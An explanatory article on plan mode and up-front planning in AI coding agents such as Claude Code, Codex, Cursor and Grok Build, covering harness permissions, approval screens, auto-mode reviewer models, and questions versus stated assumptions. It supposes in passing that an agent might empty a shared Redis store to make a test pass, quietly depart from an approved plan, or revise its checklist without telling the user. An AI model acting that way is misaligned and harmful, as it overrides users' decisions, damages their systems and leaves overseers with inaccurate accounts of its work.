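# Plan mode and up-front planning in AI coding agents: when an agent should present a plan, ask a question or state a tradeoff before it acts

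## What a coding agent decides before it writes code

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands until it has finished a software task. Plan mode is a setting in which the agent may explore the code and propose an approach, but may not edit the source until a person approves. In lighter methods that need no separate setting, the agent writes a short plan in the conversation, asks a question, or states its assumptions and carries on. The makers of these tools disagree about how much of this should happen before the first edit, as do their users.

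### From a request to an edit

The model only produces text. Everything else comes from the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and permissions. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes Claude Code, Cursor, Codex, Aider and Cline as harnesses. Two harnesses can run the same model and behave quite differently.

Willison's *How coding agents work* describes the loop that a coding agent runs. The harness first sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of instructions hidden from the user that can run to hundreds of lines, followed by the user's request. The system prompt describes the tools, which are functions the harness can run for the model. There are usually a dozen or more, and the most powerful executes terminal commands. To use a tool, the model writes the call as text in an agreed format. The harness extracts the call, runs it, adds the result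 to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between requests. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

According to course slides from UT Austin, nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. The harness can therefore always check a rule or wait for a person after the model requests an edit and before the edit is made, and every kind of approval happens at this point.

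On long tasks, the harness also records the results of each step and selects which of them go into the next model call, as *Spine* (2026) describes. A decision from the first five minutes may therefore no longer be in the model's context an hour later.

### The ReAct loop

The pattern of acting, looking at the result and choosing the next action is usually called ReAct, after the paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At step *t*, the agent has a context *c_t*, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and picks an action *a_t* from a set *A* of actions it can take in its environment. *ReAct* enlarges that set to *Â = A ∪ L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", does not affect the environment or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, *c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t)*, where later steps can use it.

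In this scheme, a plan is one of several kinds of thought. The agent can write a plan at the start, rewrite it when a test fails unexpectedly, or never write one, and nobody else has to read it.

How much the thoughts help is less clear than the method's fame suggests. With Google's PaLM-540B model, adding thoughts to actions raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several Wikipedia passages, and from 58.9% to 60.9% on the fact-checking set Fever. Yao and colleagues also reported a gain of 34 percentage points on the text game ALFWorld, but that was over agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, not over the same model acting without thoughts. They also found a failure specific to the method, in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*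 (2024) attributed the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the test problems, not to the interleaved reasoning. The agent loop probably owes much of its success in coding tools to its simplicity. Willison reckons that a basic one takes only a few dozen lines of code.

### "Add caching to the API"

Suppose a user types only "add caching to the API". The API here is the set of addresses, or endpoints, where a web service answers requests from other programs. A cache stores earlier answers so the service does not have to recompute them.

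The request doesn't specify where the cache should live. Keeping it in each server process's memory is simple, but two servers can then return different data for the same query. A shared store such as Redis keeps the servers consistent but is one more service to run. The request also leaves out how stale the data may be. A list of countries can safely be a day old, but an account balance probably can't be even a minute old. Nor does it specify which endpoints to cache. Perhaps only two of the forty are slow, and perhaps some of the others return private data, which a carelessly designed cache can send to the wrong customer.

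The agent can find out part of this itself. If the project already uses Redis to store login sessions, a search of the code will show that. But if nobody wrote down how old a price may be, the agent can't find the answer by reading, and it still has to decide what to write. Leaving out the expiry time is also a decision, since the copies may then never expire.

Before its first edit, the agent can do one of four things about the gaps:

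- Ask a clarifying question. "May product prices be up to a minute out of date?" The user supplies the missing fact and the agent waits for it.
- Lay out a tradeoff. Memory in each process needs no new service, but the servers may disagree for a while; Redis avoids that and has to be hosted and monitored. The user picks, and may not have known until then that there was anything to pick.
- Present a plan. Cache the three read-only product endpoints in Redis, expire each entry after 60 seconds, clear it when the product changes, add tests, and touch these five files. The user judges the approach as a whole.
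- Proceed on a stated assumption. "I'm assuming that product data can be a minute old." The user can object, but the work goes on meanwhile.

A plan can hide the other three moves. The 60 seconds in the plan above is an assumption listed among the steps, and a user who skims the list approves it along with everything else. The choice of Redis settles a tradeoff, but the plan doesn't mention the rejected option. This is partly by design. Claude Code's planning instructions had the model write up only the recommended approach and leave out the alternatives, as Ronacher (2025) found in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*. The same instructions had the model ask questions while it explored and settle any remaining ones before the final plan, so the four moves do combine. Ronacher gets a similar mixture without plan mode by having the agent ask clarifying questions, answering them in a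 text editor and going over a plan file in several rounds.

An agent can also make its assumption without stating it. The code may be identical, but the user has to discover the 60 seconds in the finished change. Private reasoning doesn't help much here. Since 2025 the leading models have written out their reasoning before they reply, and that text may well contain a decent plan, but a user who never reads it can't correct it.

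The harness influences which of these an agent does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* states that Claude Code's question tool needs the user's answer in every permission mode. In auto mode, now the starting mode on several subscription plans, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. This mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Given the same model and the same five-word request, an agent would probably ask fewer questions and make more assumptions in auto mode than in other modes.

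### Approving an approach and approving an action

A permission prompt covers one action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, only reads run freely, and the harness stops for approval before most file edits, shell commands and network access. For the caching task, the agent might request permission to install the Redis client library, then to edit the products file, then to run the tests. Each request is reasonable, but a user could approve twenty of them and still end up with a well-built cache in the wrong place.

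Plan approval lets the user check the approach, and it would catch that mistake if the user read the plan carefully. It would not stop the agent from running a command an hour later that empties the shared Redis store to get a test to pass and logs out every customer. The plan would not list that step, because nobody intends it when the plan is written.

Anthropic separates approving a plan from approving individual actions, but puts both decisions on one screen. The user can accept the plan and let the agent start in auto mode, accept it and review each edit by hand, or send the agent back to planning. In auto mode, the second model blocks actions that go beyond the request, target infrastructure it does not recognise, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. These checks cover harm and scope, so the model would allow a 60-second expiry whether the user wanted 60 seconds or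 five.

The difference between approving a plan and approving each action is larger in long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 agent actions over 22 minutes, in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent's workspace. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. Someone approving every action would have had to notice those two among the other 96. A plan might have shown beforehand that the agent meant to send a message, but probably not that it would choose the wrong recipient.

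### From ReAct to plan modes

Yao and colleagues released ReAct in October 2022. Researchers soon tried the opposite order, having the model write a whole plan before carrying out any of it. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023), Wang and colleagues did this for arithmetic and other reasoning problems by adding little more than an instruction to devise a plan and then follow it.

Coding tools first applied the idea by dividing the work. In September 2024, Aider, an open-source terminal agent, introduced a setup in which an "architect" model describes a change and another model turns the description into file edits. In early 2025, Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code, let users switch between a Plan mode and an Act mode. Claude Code added a plan mode that year, and Cursor, an AI code editor, added one in October.

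In December 2025 Ronacher observed that pi, a rival to Claude Code, had no plan mode and that Amp, another rival, was removing its own. Ronacher had looked into Claude Code's plan mode to see what a non-user was missing, and found that it was mostly a fairly short extra prompt, some reminders and a confirmation screen. Ronacher wondered why the interface should have to change state if a user can simply ask the model to plan.

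OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a move from short, self-contained exchanges to delegated tasks that an agent works on alone for minutes or hours. If the user is away during that time, the agent can build on a bad assumption that a user following each step could have corrected as it appeared.

### How long the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it. Its researchers fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that human time, and the agent's "time horizon" is the duration at which the chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between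 tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

The length of task that AI models can finish has grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that it rose from about five hours to about twelve between two Claude models released two and a half months apart, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the newer one. METR's old tasks had become too short to measure the best models. In November 2026 its staff published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, with much longer tasks, though most of the human times for these are estimates. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent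 models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Figures from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the shares were 23% and 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the mix of tasks changed in between, so some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's data from the summer, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

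*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% reliability rather than 50%, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. I would not put much weight on the exact multiples because they depend on the extrapolation, but the direction of the gap fits OpenAI's own success rates.

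Part of the gap probably comes from how well people specify the work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. So do the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which many experiments on coding agents use. It consists of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, screened by human annotators to remove those too vague to solve. The agent receives the issue text and the code, has nobody to ask, and succeeds if its change makes the project's tests pass.

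The request "Add caching to the API" would have failed that screening. An agent that can do a week of well-specified work can build any of the caches the user might have meant, but it can also do a lot of work on the wrong one. Failures along the way add to the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a task that needs twenty operations but takes eighty because the agent keeps retrying.

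## How a plan mode works, from request to approval

A user who wants to read about the cache before the agent builds it can switch Claude Code into plan mode and type the same five words. The agent then reads the project, runs some commands, writes its plan to a file and calls a tool that opens an approval screen. Once the user approves, Claude Code leaves plan mode and the agent starts editing. The details change often. Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 describes firmer limits than Ronacher found in December 2025.

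### Entering plan mode

In the terminal, Shift+Tab cycles through the permission modes, and typing `/plan` in front of a prompt also enters plan mode. A command-line flag starts the program in plan mode, and a team can make plan mode the default for a project's terminal sessions. Since version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic, terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every subscription plan, and switching from there to plan mode takes three key presses.

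Anthropic says that choosing Plan mode in Claude Code's VS Code extension or desktop app applies only to the current conversation, whereas a choice of Manual or Auto carries over to later ones.

The agent can also put itself into plan mode with a tool named EnterPlanMode, which Ronacher found has the same effect as the user pressing Shift+Tab. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists EnterPlanMode as needing no permission and ExitPlanMode as requiring it, so the agent can stop itself from editing at any time but must get a person's approval to start again.

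### What the agent may read and run

For the caching task, the agent would search the code for an existing use of Redis, open the endpoint files and look at how many servers run the service. Reading and searching inside the project need no approval. The agent might also want to run the tests, to learn whether they pass before it changes anything, or to time a few requests and find the slow endpoints. Those are shell commands, and a shell command can do almost anything. What happens to one depends on the session, as Anthropic sets out:

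- If auto mode is available, its second model also reviews commands during planning. Approved commands run, Claude Code blocks the rejected ones, and the user sees no prompt. This is the default, and a setting turns it off.
- If auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned that setting off, Claude Code asks the user about every command outside a built-in read-only set. It asks even if the user normally lets commands run freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area of the machine.
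- In an interactive terminal session where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether, neither check applies, apart from a few actions that always prompt.

In Manual mode, only reads run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, plan mode also lets any command the second model approves run without one. Someone who switches from Manual mode to plan mode will therefore usually see fewer prompts, even though plan mode is stricter about edits.

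The rules for commands have also changed. Ronacher recalls giving up on plan mode in its early days because it did not inherit permissions the user had already granted, so it asked for approval all the time. According to Anthropic, most sessions in versions 2.1.212 to 2.1.217 went back to asking the user about any command that was not read-only, even where the second model could have reviewed it. Two developers may disagree about whether plan mode is tiresome because they used different versions.

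The second model's default block list includes production deployments, force pushes (which overwrite a project's shared history) and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. These entries don't cover every change a command can make. An ordinary test run, for example, can leave logs and temporary files behind, and the model has no obvious reason to block it. Anthropic says that Claude "does not edit your source" in plan mode, which is a narrower promise than leaving the whole machine unchanged.

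### The plan file and the four phases

The plan is a Markdown file, which is plain text with light formatting. Ronacher found no structure in it beyond the text itself. The agent writes the plan with the same tool it uses to edit code, and under the planning instructions it may edit no other file. Anthropic's default location for these files is a folder in the user's home directory, outside the project. A setting puts them in the project instead, where a team can keep them with the code.

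The instructions that Ronacher read in December 2025 suggested four phases.

First, the agent works out what the user wants by reading the code and asking questions. The instructions for this stage covered running several "tasks" in parallel. *Claude Code Tools*, a tool list from the same month, describes a task as a separate agent that the main one launches to handle a piece of the work.

The second phase is design. The main agent briefs another agent on what it has learned, including file names, traces of how the code runs, the requirements and the constraints, and asks it for a detailed implementation plan. For the cache, the brief might include the path of a request from the web server to the database, that two servers share the load, and the user's answer about how old a price may be. If the main agent leaves out that answer, the other agent will have to guess it when designing the cache.

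In the third step, review, the main agent reads the files that the other agents marked as critical, checks the design against the original request, and uses the question tool to resolve anything still open. It then writes the final plan, which includes the paths of the critical files to change. The instructions were to make the plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively".

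Those two aims conflict. A plan for the cache that a user can scan in ten seconds will give the endpoints and the expiry time, but probably not the cache key, the label under which the service stores each answer. If the key for a private page leaves out the customer's identity, the cache will send one customer's data to another. The agent could make this mistake, or avoid it, without mentioning the key in the plan.

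It is unclear how much the phases change the agent's behaviour. In limited testing, Ronacher saw little difference between the agent's tool use in plan mode and its normal tool use, but thought that personal prompting habits might explain this. Ronacher also thought that a user could get most of the effect, apart from the approval screen, by pasting a version of the same instructions into an ordinary conversation.

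### The tool that ends planning

When the plan is ready, the agent calls ExitPlanMode. In December 2025, this tool signalled the end of planning and read the plan from a file on disk instead of taking it as an input. The approval screen therefore showed the text of that file, not what the agent had last written in the conversation. Ronacher notes that the agent can call the tools for entering and leaving plan mode itself, so the confirmation screen can also appear unprompted, with an error message that there is no plan.

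The tool's description restricted its use to tasks that require writing code. If a user in plan mode asks how the login system works, the agent should answer and stay in plan mode, since there is nothing to approve. The description also required the agent to make sure the plan was clear and unambiguous before using the tool.

Plan approval in Claude Code is technically a permission prompt for a single tool call, ExitPlanMode. The user judges a whole approach, but the harness handles the answer much as it would an answer about one command. This matters in unattended runs, for which Anthropic offers a setting that denies anything that would otherwise wait for a person. With the setting on, Claude Code removes the question tool and, except for members of an agent team, both plan-mode tools. A session already in plan mode then can't leave it on its own.

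### The approval screen

The screen shows the plan and normally offers three answers, as Anthropic describes them:

- "Yes, and use auto mode" approves the plan and lets the agent work while the second model reviews its actions. If auto mode is unavailable, the option reads "Yes, auto-accept edits".
- "Yes, manually approve edits" approves the plan, but the user still reviews each edit.
- "No, keep planning" leaves the agent in plan mode, and the user tells it what to change.

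Both approvals set a new permission mode, regardless of which mode the session used before. A user who started in Manual mode and takes the first option gets fewer prompts than before, while one who started in auto mode and takes the second gets more. As of July 2026, xAI's rival agent, Grok Build, instead restores the automatic-approval setting from before planning when planning ends, according to its documentation, *Plan Mode*.

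Claude Code's version is convenient, but it makes the user decide on both the design and how closely to watch the work with one keystroke. A user who is sure about Redis but doubts the agent's execution needs the second option, and must then respond to a prompt for every edit.

Shift+Tab leaves plan mode while the agent is working but approves the plan once the approval screen is open, so a user trying to leave can approve the plan by mistake. In its documentation, Anthropic now tells users to press Esc first if they want to leave from that screen. An earlier version of the page said only that Shift+Tab leaves plan mode without approving the plan.

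#### Editing the plan by hand

The user can press Ctrl+G to open the plan in a text editor instead of describing a change to the agent. Changing "60 seconds" to "5 seconds", or adding a line that rules out the account endpoints, is faster this way than another round of planning. Editing the plan directly also avoids the risk that the agent rewrites parts the user was happy with.

Ronacher complained in 2025 that the plan file was out of sight in a folder, and preferred a visible file to read and edit before the agent did anything. The editor shortcut and the setting that moves plans into the project partly address this, but the user still has to think to look at the plan.

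#### Clearing the planning context

Planning can fill much of the model's context with file contents, search results and abandoned ideas. An Anthropic setting, off by default, adds another option at the top of the approval screen. Choosing this option approves the plan, clears the conversation and starts the work from the plan alone. Its label shows how much of the context planning used.

Clearing the context loses anything the plan doesn't record. Suppose the user explained during planning that a shop assistant reads prices off the screen to customers, and the agent chose a 60-second expiry for that reason. If the plan records only the number, an agent that later has trouble with expiry may change it to ten minutes, with no way of knowing why that is bad. The planning instructions make this more likely because they have the model leave out the options it rejected. A user who intends to clear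 the context should check that the plan includes reasons as well as steps.

### Enforced limits and prompted ones

Ronacher expected Claude Code's tools to become read-only in plan mode, but found that the file-editing tool was still available. Plan mode changed the text the model received. That text began with an instruction that the model "MUST NOT make any edits" except to the plan file, or run any tool that was not read-only, and it specifically prohibited configuration changes and commits. The model received reminders of these rules at intervals. *Claude Code Tools* is consistent with this account, since its list of 18 tools available on 9 December 2025 includes those for editing and writing files as well as the two for plan mode.

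According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions with bypass permissions available. An earlier version of the page applied the exception to all sessions with bypass permissions available.

Anthropic may have strengthened the block after Ronacher looked, but both accounts could also have been true at the same time. The harness gives the model a list of tools and separately checks each call, so a tool can appear in the list and still fail when the model uses it on the wrong file. Claude Code has a good reason to work this way, because the agent needs the edit tool to write its plan. If the model obeys the reminders, it never makes a forbidden call, so an observer never sees the check block one. The constant requests for approval that Ronacher remembered also suggest that the permission system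 was active in early plan mode. Ronacher's phrase "no other enforcement from what I can tell" referred to whether anything besides the prompt made the agent write a plan file, not to the block.

The current division between the harness and the model is fairly clear. The harness blocks edits to the source, checks commands, opens the approval screen and sets the permission mode afterwards. The quality of the plan depends on the prompt and the model. No rule in the harness makes the agent read the deployment files, ask about stale prices or compare its design with the request. The harness can guarantee that the user gets a screen before the first edit, but that screen may hold only three vague lines. According to xAI, Grok Build opens the review even when the plan is empty.

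### How other products do it

The makers of coding agents largely agree about which tasks are worth planning. Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends it for features with several valid approaches, work that touches many files and unclear requirements. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, which covers its Cortex Code agent, gives a very similar list and excludes typos, single-file changes and tasks with clear, specific instructions. xAI also advises against planning for renames, obvious bug fixes and pure research. A request such as "Add caching to the API" would qualify for a plan under all three companies' guidance.

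Products differ more in who decides that a task qualifies for plan mode. Cursor suggests it when the user types keywords that indicate a complex task, but this could easily miss a short request such as the one about caching. In Cortex Code, the agent can propose the switch, and the user accepts or declines in a dialog. Similarly, in Gemini CLI, Google's terminal tool, the agent calls a tool to enter plan mode and the user confirms. In Grok Build and Claude Code, the agent can enter without confirmation. Entering plan mode needlessly puts nothing at risk, but a user in a hurry may resent the delay.

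Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate controls for planning and for preventing changes. OpenAI advises users who want to plan without making changes to switch to read-only permissions, which the harness sets. Plan mode is one of Codex's "collaboration modes", and OpenAI's *tui*, a change to the terminal interface, added a `/plan` command that switches to it. The instructions for that mode, in OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, divide the work into three phases and have the model "chat" its way to a very detailed plan before finalising it. Under Claude Code's prompt, the agent investigates and then returns with a document, while under the Codex prompt it does more of the planning in conversation with the user. A user who takes part in that conversation will probably spend longer on the plan but find fewer surprises in it at the end.

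JetBrains' agent Junie also has a plan mode, and Salesforce's *Plan Mode* describes the one in Agentforce Vibes, the company's coding assistant.

| Product and maker | Who starts planning | What stands between the agent and an edit | The plan | What approval triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Anthropic | User or agent | The harness blocks source edits, with an exception for some sessions that can bypass permissions | Markdown file, by default in the home directory | Editing starts in the permission mode the user picks |
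| Cursor | User, sometimes after a suggestion from the software | The agent plans first, and building waits for the user's click | Markdown file in the home directory, or in the workspace if the user saves it there | The agent builds the plan |
| Codex, OpenAI | User | Plan-mode instructions, with read-only permissions as a separate control | Takes shape in the conversation | Codex switches to its Default mode and implements |
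| Grok Build, xAI | User or agent | The harness rejects the edit tools on every file except the plan | Session plan file, which the user can reopen | Building starts under the earlier automatic-approval setting |
| Gemini CLI, Google | Agent, often at the user's request, and the user confirms | The harness restricts the agent to read-only tools | The agent presents it through an exit tool | Implementation starts |
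| Junie, JetBrains | User | Junie produces a plan instead of editing files | A "living design document" with scope, decisions and reasons | Junie switches to implementation |
| Agentforce Vibes, Salesforce | User, with a button in the chat | The agent plans before it executes anything | A structured plan for multi-step work | The tool switches to Agent mode and starts |

"Blocked" means different things in different rows. Grok Build refuses edits to other files even when the user has chosen to approve everything automatically. But xAI cautions that the block covers only the edit tools, so the ordinary permission settings still matter during planning. Gemini CLI instead limits which tools the agent can use. Users cannot tell from the label "plan mode" how much of the restriction the software enforces and how much the model is only asked to follow.

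The review screens differ too. In Grok Build, the user can comment on a particular line or range of the plan, as in a code review. In Cursor, according to Smith's *Introducing Plan Mode*, the user can edit the plan directly and add or remove items from its to-do list. In Codex, a change by Cunningham, *Improve Plan mode reasoning selection flow (#12303)*, lets the user choose how much reasoning the model should do before it starts to implement. A team could pay for more reasoning during planning and use a cheaper setting for implementation.

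Docker's *Session Plan Tool* gives an agent a minimal tool with the same name as Google's, `exit_plan_mode`, which checks that a plan exists and reports that it is ready for review. The tool doesn't ask the user for approval or switch to another agent, so an agent may report a finished plan without waiting for approval. Developers who build a product on the tool have to add the approval request and the switch themselves.

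### What approval does not settle

When the user approves a plan in Claude Code, the session switches to a new permission mode and, if it has no name yet, gets a title drawn from the plan. The agent can then work from the plan's text, but approval does not turn the steps into rules.

The caching plan named five files. A harness could block edits to any others, but approval in Claude Code sets a permission mode for the session, not a list of permitted files. If the agent finds halfway through that another file also changes product prices, it can edit that file to clear the cache there too, and most users would want it to. But it can also drop the tests, or respond to a failed Redis library install by keeping the cache in each server's memory, which would reverse the decision the user most wanted to check.

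Whether anyone notices the change depends on the option the user chose. With manual approval, the user sees each edit and can compare it with the plan, though by the fifteenth edit they may not remember the plan. In auto mode, the second model would probably approve the change, because an in-memory cache clearly fits the request to "add caching to the API".

A user who needs a firm limit has to set it outside the plan, because a line such as "leave the billing code alone" is only an instruction to the model. A deny rule in Claude Code's settings blocks the edit tools on the files it names, and it applies in every permission mode, before and after the user approves the plan. An ask rule forces a prompt for a particular kind of action, even in auto mode. Docker lets a developer give the building agent a tool to read the plan but none to rewrite it, which protects the document but doesn't stop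 the agent from departing from the plan.

One argument for a flexible plan is that the agent writes it before changing any code, and some facts emerge only when the code runs. If the harness held the agent to every step, each surprise would either stop the work or, worse, leave the agent carrying out a bad plan. Junie updates the plan when requirements change in the same session. Cortex Code's agent, by contrast, will not propose plan mode while it is carrying out an approved plan, so a surprise partway through does not lead to a new plan unless the user intervenes.

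When a result doesn't match what the user wanted, Cursor recommends reverting the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again, which it says is often faster than fixing the work through follow-up prompts. This is good advice for a cache in the wrong place, since undoing edits to five files takes seconds. It works less well for anything the agent did outside those files. If the agent emptied the shared Redis store, for example, reverting the code does not restore the login sessions.

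## Lighter methods: inline plans, questions and stated assumptions

An agent can settle most of the open points about the cache without entering plan mode. It can announce a plan and begin, keep a visible checklist, ask about one detail, or state its assumptions. With these methods, the harness allows edits before the user approves an approach. The methods work only if the user reads what the agent writes. They differ in how much of the user's time they take and which mistakes they fail to catch.

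### A plan in one message

After looking at the project, the agent might write, "I'll cache the three product endpoints in Redis with a 60-second expiry, clear an entry when its product changes, and add tests," and then start. The user can read this in five seconds and interrupt if Redis is the wrong choice. ChatGPT has a version of this for ordinary questions. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking, added to ChatGPT in March 2026, can give its plan up front so that the user can redirect it while it works.

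An inline plan only helps a user who is watching. Someone who reads it half an hour later finds Redis already in the code. The user can tell the agent to wait for an answer, but the harness doesn't enforce that instruction. A one-sentence plan also leaves out even more than a plan file does. It won't mention the cache key, for instance, so a user reading the plan wouldn't spot a key that mixes up two customers' data.

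Announcing a plan can also end the work early. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide*, which covers GPT-5.3-Codex, advises developers who build their own harness to remove all instructions that ask for an upfront plan or status updates, because they can make the model stop before it finishes the task. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a message that contains only a plan calls no tool, and a reply without a tool call ends the agent loop.

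### A visible to-do list

In Codex, the agent keeps a checklist with a tool named `update_plan`. For the cache, the steps might be to find the slow endpoints, add the Redis client, wrap the product queries, clear entries when a product changes, and run the tests. The list shows the user how far the work has got, and keeping it takes a few tool calls.

A checklist can show that a step is missing, such as the tests, but it is a poor way to catch a bad decision. For example, the item "Wrap the product queries" doesn't show whether the cache expiry is five seconds or ten minutes.

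In its suggested prompt for Codex, OpenAI tells the model to skip the list for roughly the easiest quarter of tasks and never to write a single-step plan. Before finishing, the model must mark every item as done, blocked or cancelled, and give a reason for the last two. OpenAI also tells it to update the list without messaging the user about the change. If the agent replaces "add the Redis client" with "keep the cache in memory", a user who isn't looking at the list isn't told until the end.

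Block's agent goose creates its checklist automatically when a task has two or more steps, involves several files or has an uncertain scope. In *Does Your AI Agent Need a Plan?*, Scarlett describes this as a plan that emerges from the work instead of preceding it.

Some teams don't want the agent's built-in list at all. *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's tool was always on until 31 August 2026, when a change made it opt-in. The change matters most to teams that already track their work in a system such as Jira or Linear, or whose own application manages the agent's plans. If the built-in tool is also on, they can end up with two lists that disagree.

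### A question with options

Claude Code's question tool shows the user a multiple-choice question to answer from the keyboard. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code* describes questions that come with recommendations and an explanation under each option. For the cache, the agent might ask how old a product price may be and offer five seconds, one minute and one hour. It might recommend one minute and note under each option how much it would reduce the load on the database.

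Answering takes the user a few seconds, but the interruption can delay the work for longer. If the user has gone to lunch, the agent waits an hour for an answer about one number.

The format can also steer the answer, because the agent chooses the options and may leave out the right one. For example, the endpoints may be slow because a database table lacks an index, in which case nobody needs a cache. A user who picks "one minute" from three durations has accepted the cache without considering whether it is needed. The explanations help a user who doesn't know what an expiry time is, but people in a hurry are probably drawn to the recommended option whether or not it is correct.

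The agent doesn't always have to stop while it waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes an asynchronous question tool that an application can provide, which lets the model ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This works well for the expiry time, since the agent can write the Redis code and most of the tests and fill in the number later. Nearly everything else depends on the choice between Redis and in-process memory, so the tool is a poor fit for that question.

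### Two or three approaches side by side

When the user needs to weigh a tradeoff rather than supply a fact, a short comparison of the options is more informative than a bare question. For the cache, the agent could offer cache headers as a third option alongside in-process memory and Redis. Cache headers let customers' browsers store responses and take very little code, but the service can't easily withdraw an old price once a browser has stored it.

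The user needs a minute to read the three options and enough knowledge to choose. The agent has to investigate approaches it will then throw away, which takes more work than investigating one. A comparison can also mislead if the agent has already settled on an approach and describes the others only well enough to reject them.

Takeuchi (竹内, 2026), in *Claude CodeのPlan modeをやめてみる* ("Trying to do without Claude Code's plan mode"), reproduces Claude's comparison of interface frameworks for a small personal web app it was helping to design. Claude recommended Next.js, gave four reasons and described three alternatives. It then added that Next.js was more than a private app needed and that a simpler combination was also a strong choice. A plan that contained only the recommendation would have left out that qualification.

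### A stated assumption

A stated assumption such as "I'm assuming that product data can be a minute old" takes the user almost no time to read. Whether it protects the user depends on where the agent writes it. The user will probably see it in the final message, while the next developer will see it in a code comment, perhaps a year later. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, a developer asks for Python code to be rewritten in JavaScript and wants only code back. The approved response assumes Node.js, a common environment for running JavaScript, and notes this in a comment at the top. The response that OpenAI marks as a violation asks which environment the code will run in.

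OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 includes a prompt that limits the method to "reasonable, reversible assumptions". The expiry time qualifies because it is a single number in the code that takes seconds to change. An assumption that the order-history endpoint returns nothing private isn't reversible, because if it is wrong and the cache serves one customer's orders to another, correcting the code can't undo the disclosure.

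The agent can only state the assumptions it has recognized as assumptions. Questions and plans have the same limitation, but a plan at least shows the 60 seconds to a reader who may notice them.

### A plan file kept with the code

Cursor and Claude Code can save their plans in the project, but a team can also use plan files without a plan mode. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes how to do this with two text files. One defines what a plan must contain. The other, AGENTS.md, holds standing instructions that Codex loads automatically, including a short rule to use such a plan for complex features and significant refactors, from design to implementation. OpenAI calls the plan an "ExecPlan" but points out that the name is arbitrary and that Codex has no training on it. Codex relies on the definition in the file, which a team can change.

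The user can also write the file. In goose, a developer who has already made the decisions lists the files to change, the expected results and the checks to run in a Markdown file, then starts the agent on it with one command. Scarlett recommends this for people who have sketched the design elsewhere or know the code well.

A plan file for the cache can keep details that a chat message would lose, such as the reason for the 60-second expiry. Colleagues can also comment on it before any code exists, but someone has to write, read and update it. A plan that still lists Redis after the team has moved to another store is worse than no plan, because the next agent may follow it.

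### Interviews and the grill-me skill

In an interview, the agent leads by asking the user questions before it plans. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests this for users with a rough idea that they can't yet describe well, and suggests they tell Codex to challenge their assumptions before it writes code. Anthropic has published a similar prompt, reproduced in jaan-to's *Best Practices for Claude Code*, in which the user tells Claude to ask about implementation, interface, edge cases, concerns and tradeoffs until they have covered everything, then write a specification to a file.

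Takeuchi, of the Japanese company FIXER, describes one such method in detail. It uses "grill-me", a skill that the developer Matt Pocock published. A skill is a file of instructions that the user can invoke by name, and this one is only a few lines long. It has the agent interview the user about every aspect of a plan, asking one question at a time and recommending an answer to each. The agent follows each branch of the decision tree and resolves the decisions that depend on one another.

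The last rule matters because an answer can make later questions unnecessary. If the user limits the cache to public product data, the agent doesn't need to ask how to separate customers in the cache key. If the user rules out Redis, it doesn't need to ask what should happen when Redis is down. A batch of ten questions would include both.

Takeuchi turned to the skill after growing dissatisfied with plan mode and Claude Opus 4.7. The plans were long and looked plausible, so Takeuchi tended to approve them without much thought. The model then carried out each one, including the parts that contradicted earlier work. The project ended up with duplicate functions and two incompatible ways of passing data around the interface. Takeuchi blames this less on plan mode than on running a capable model with no standard to follow.

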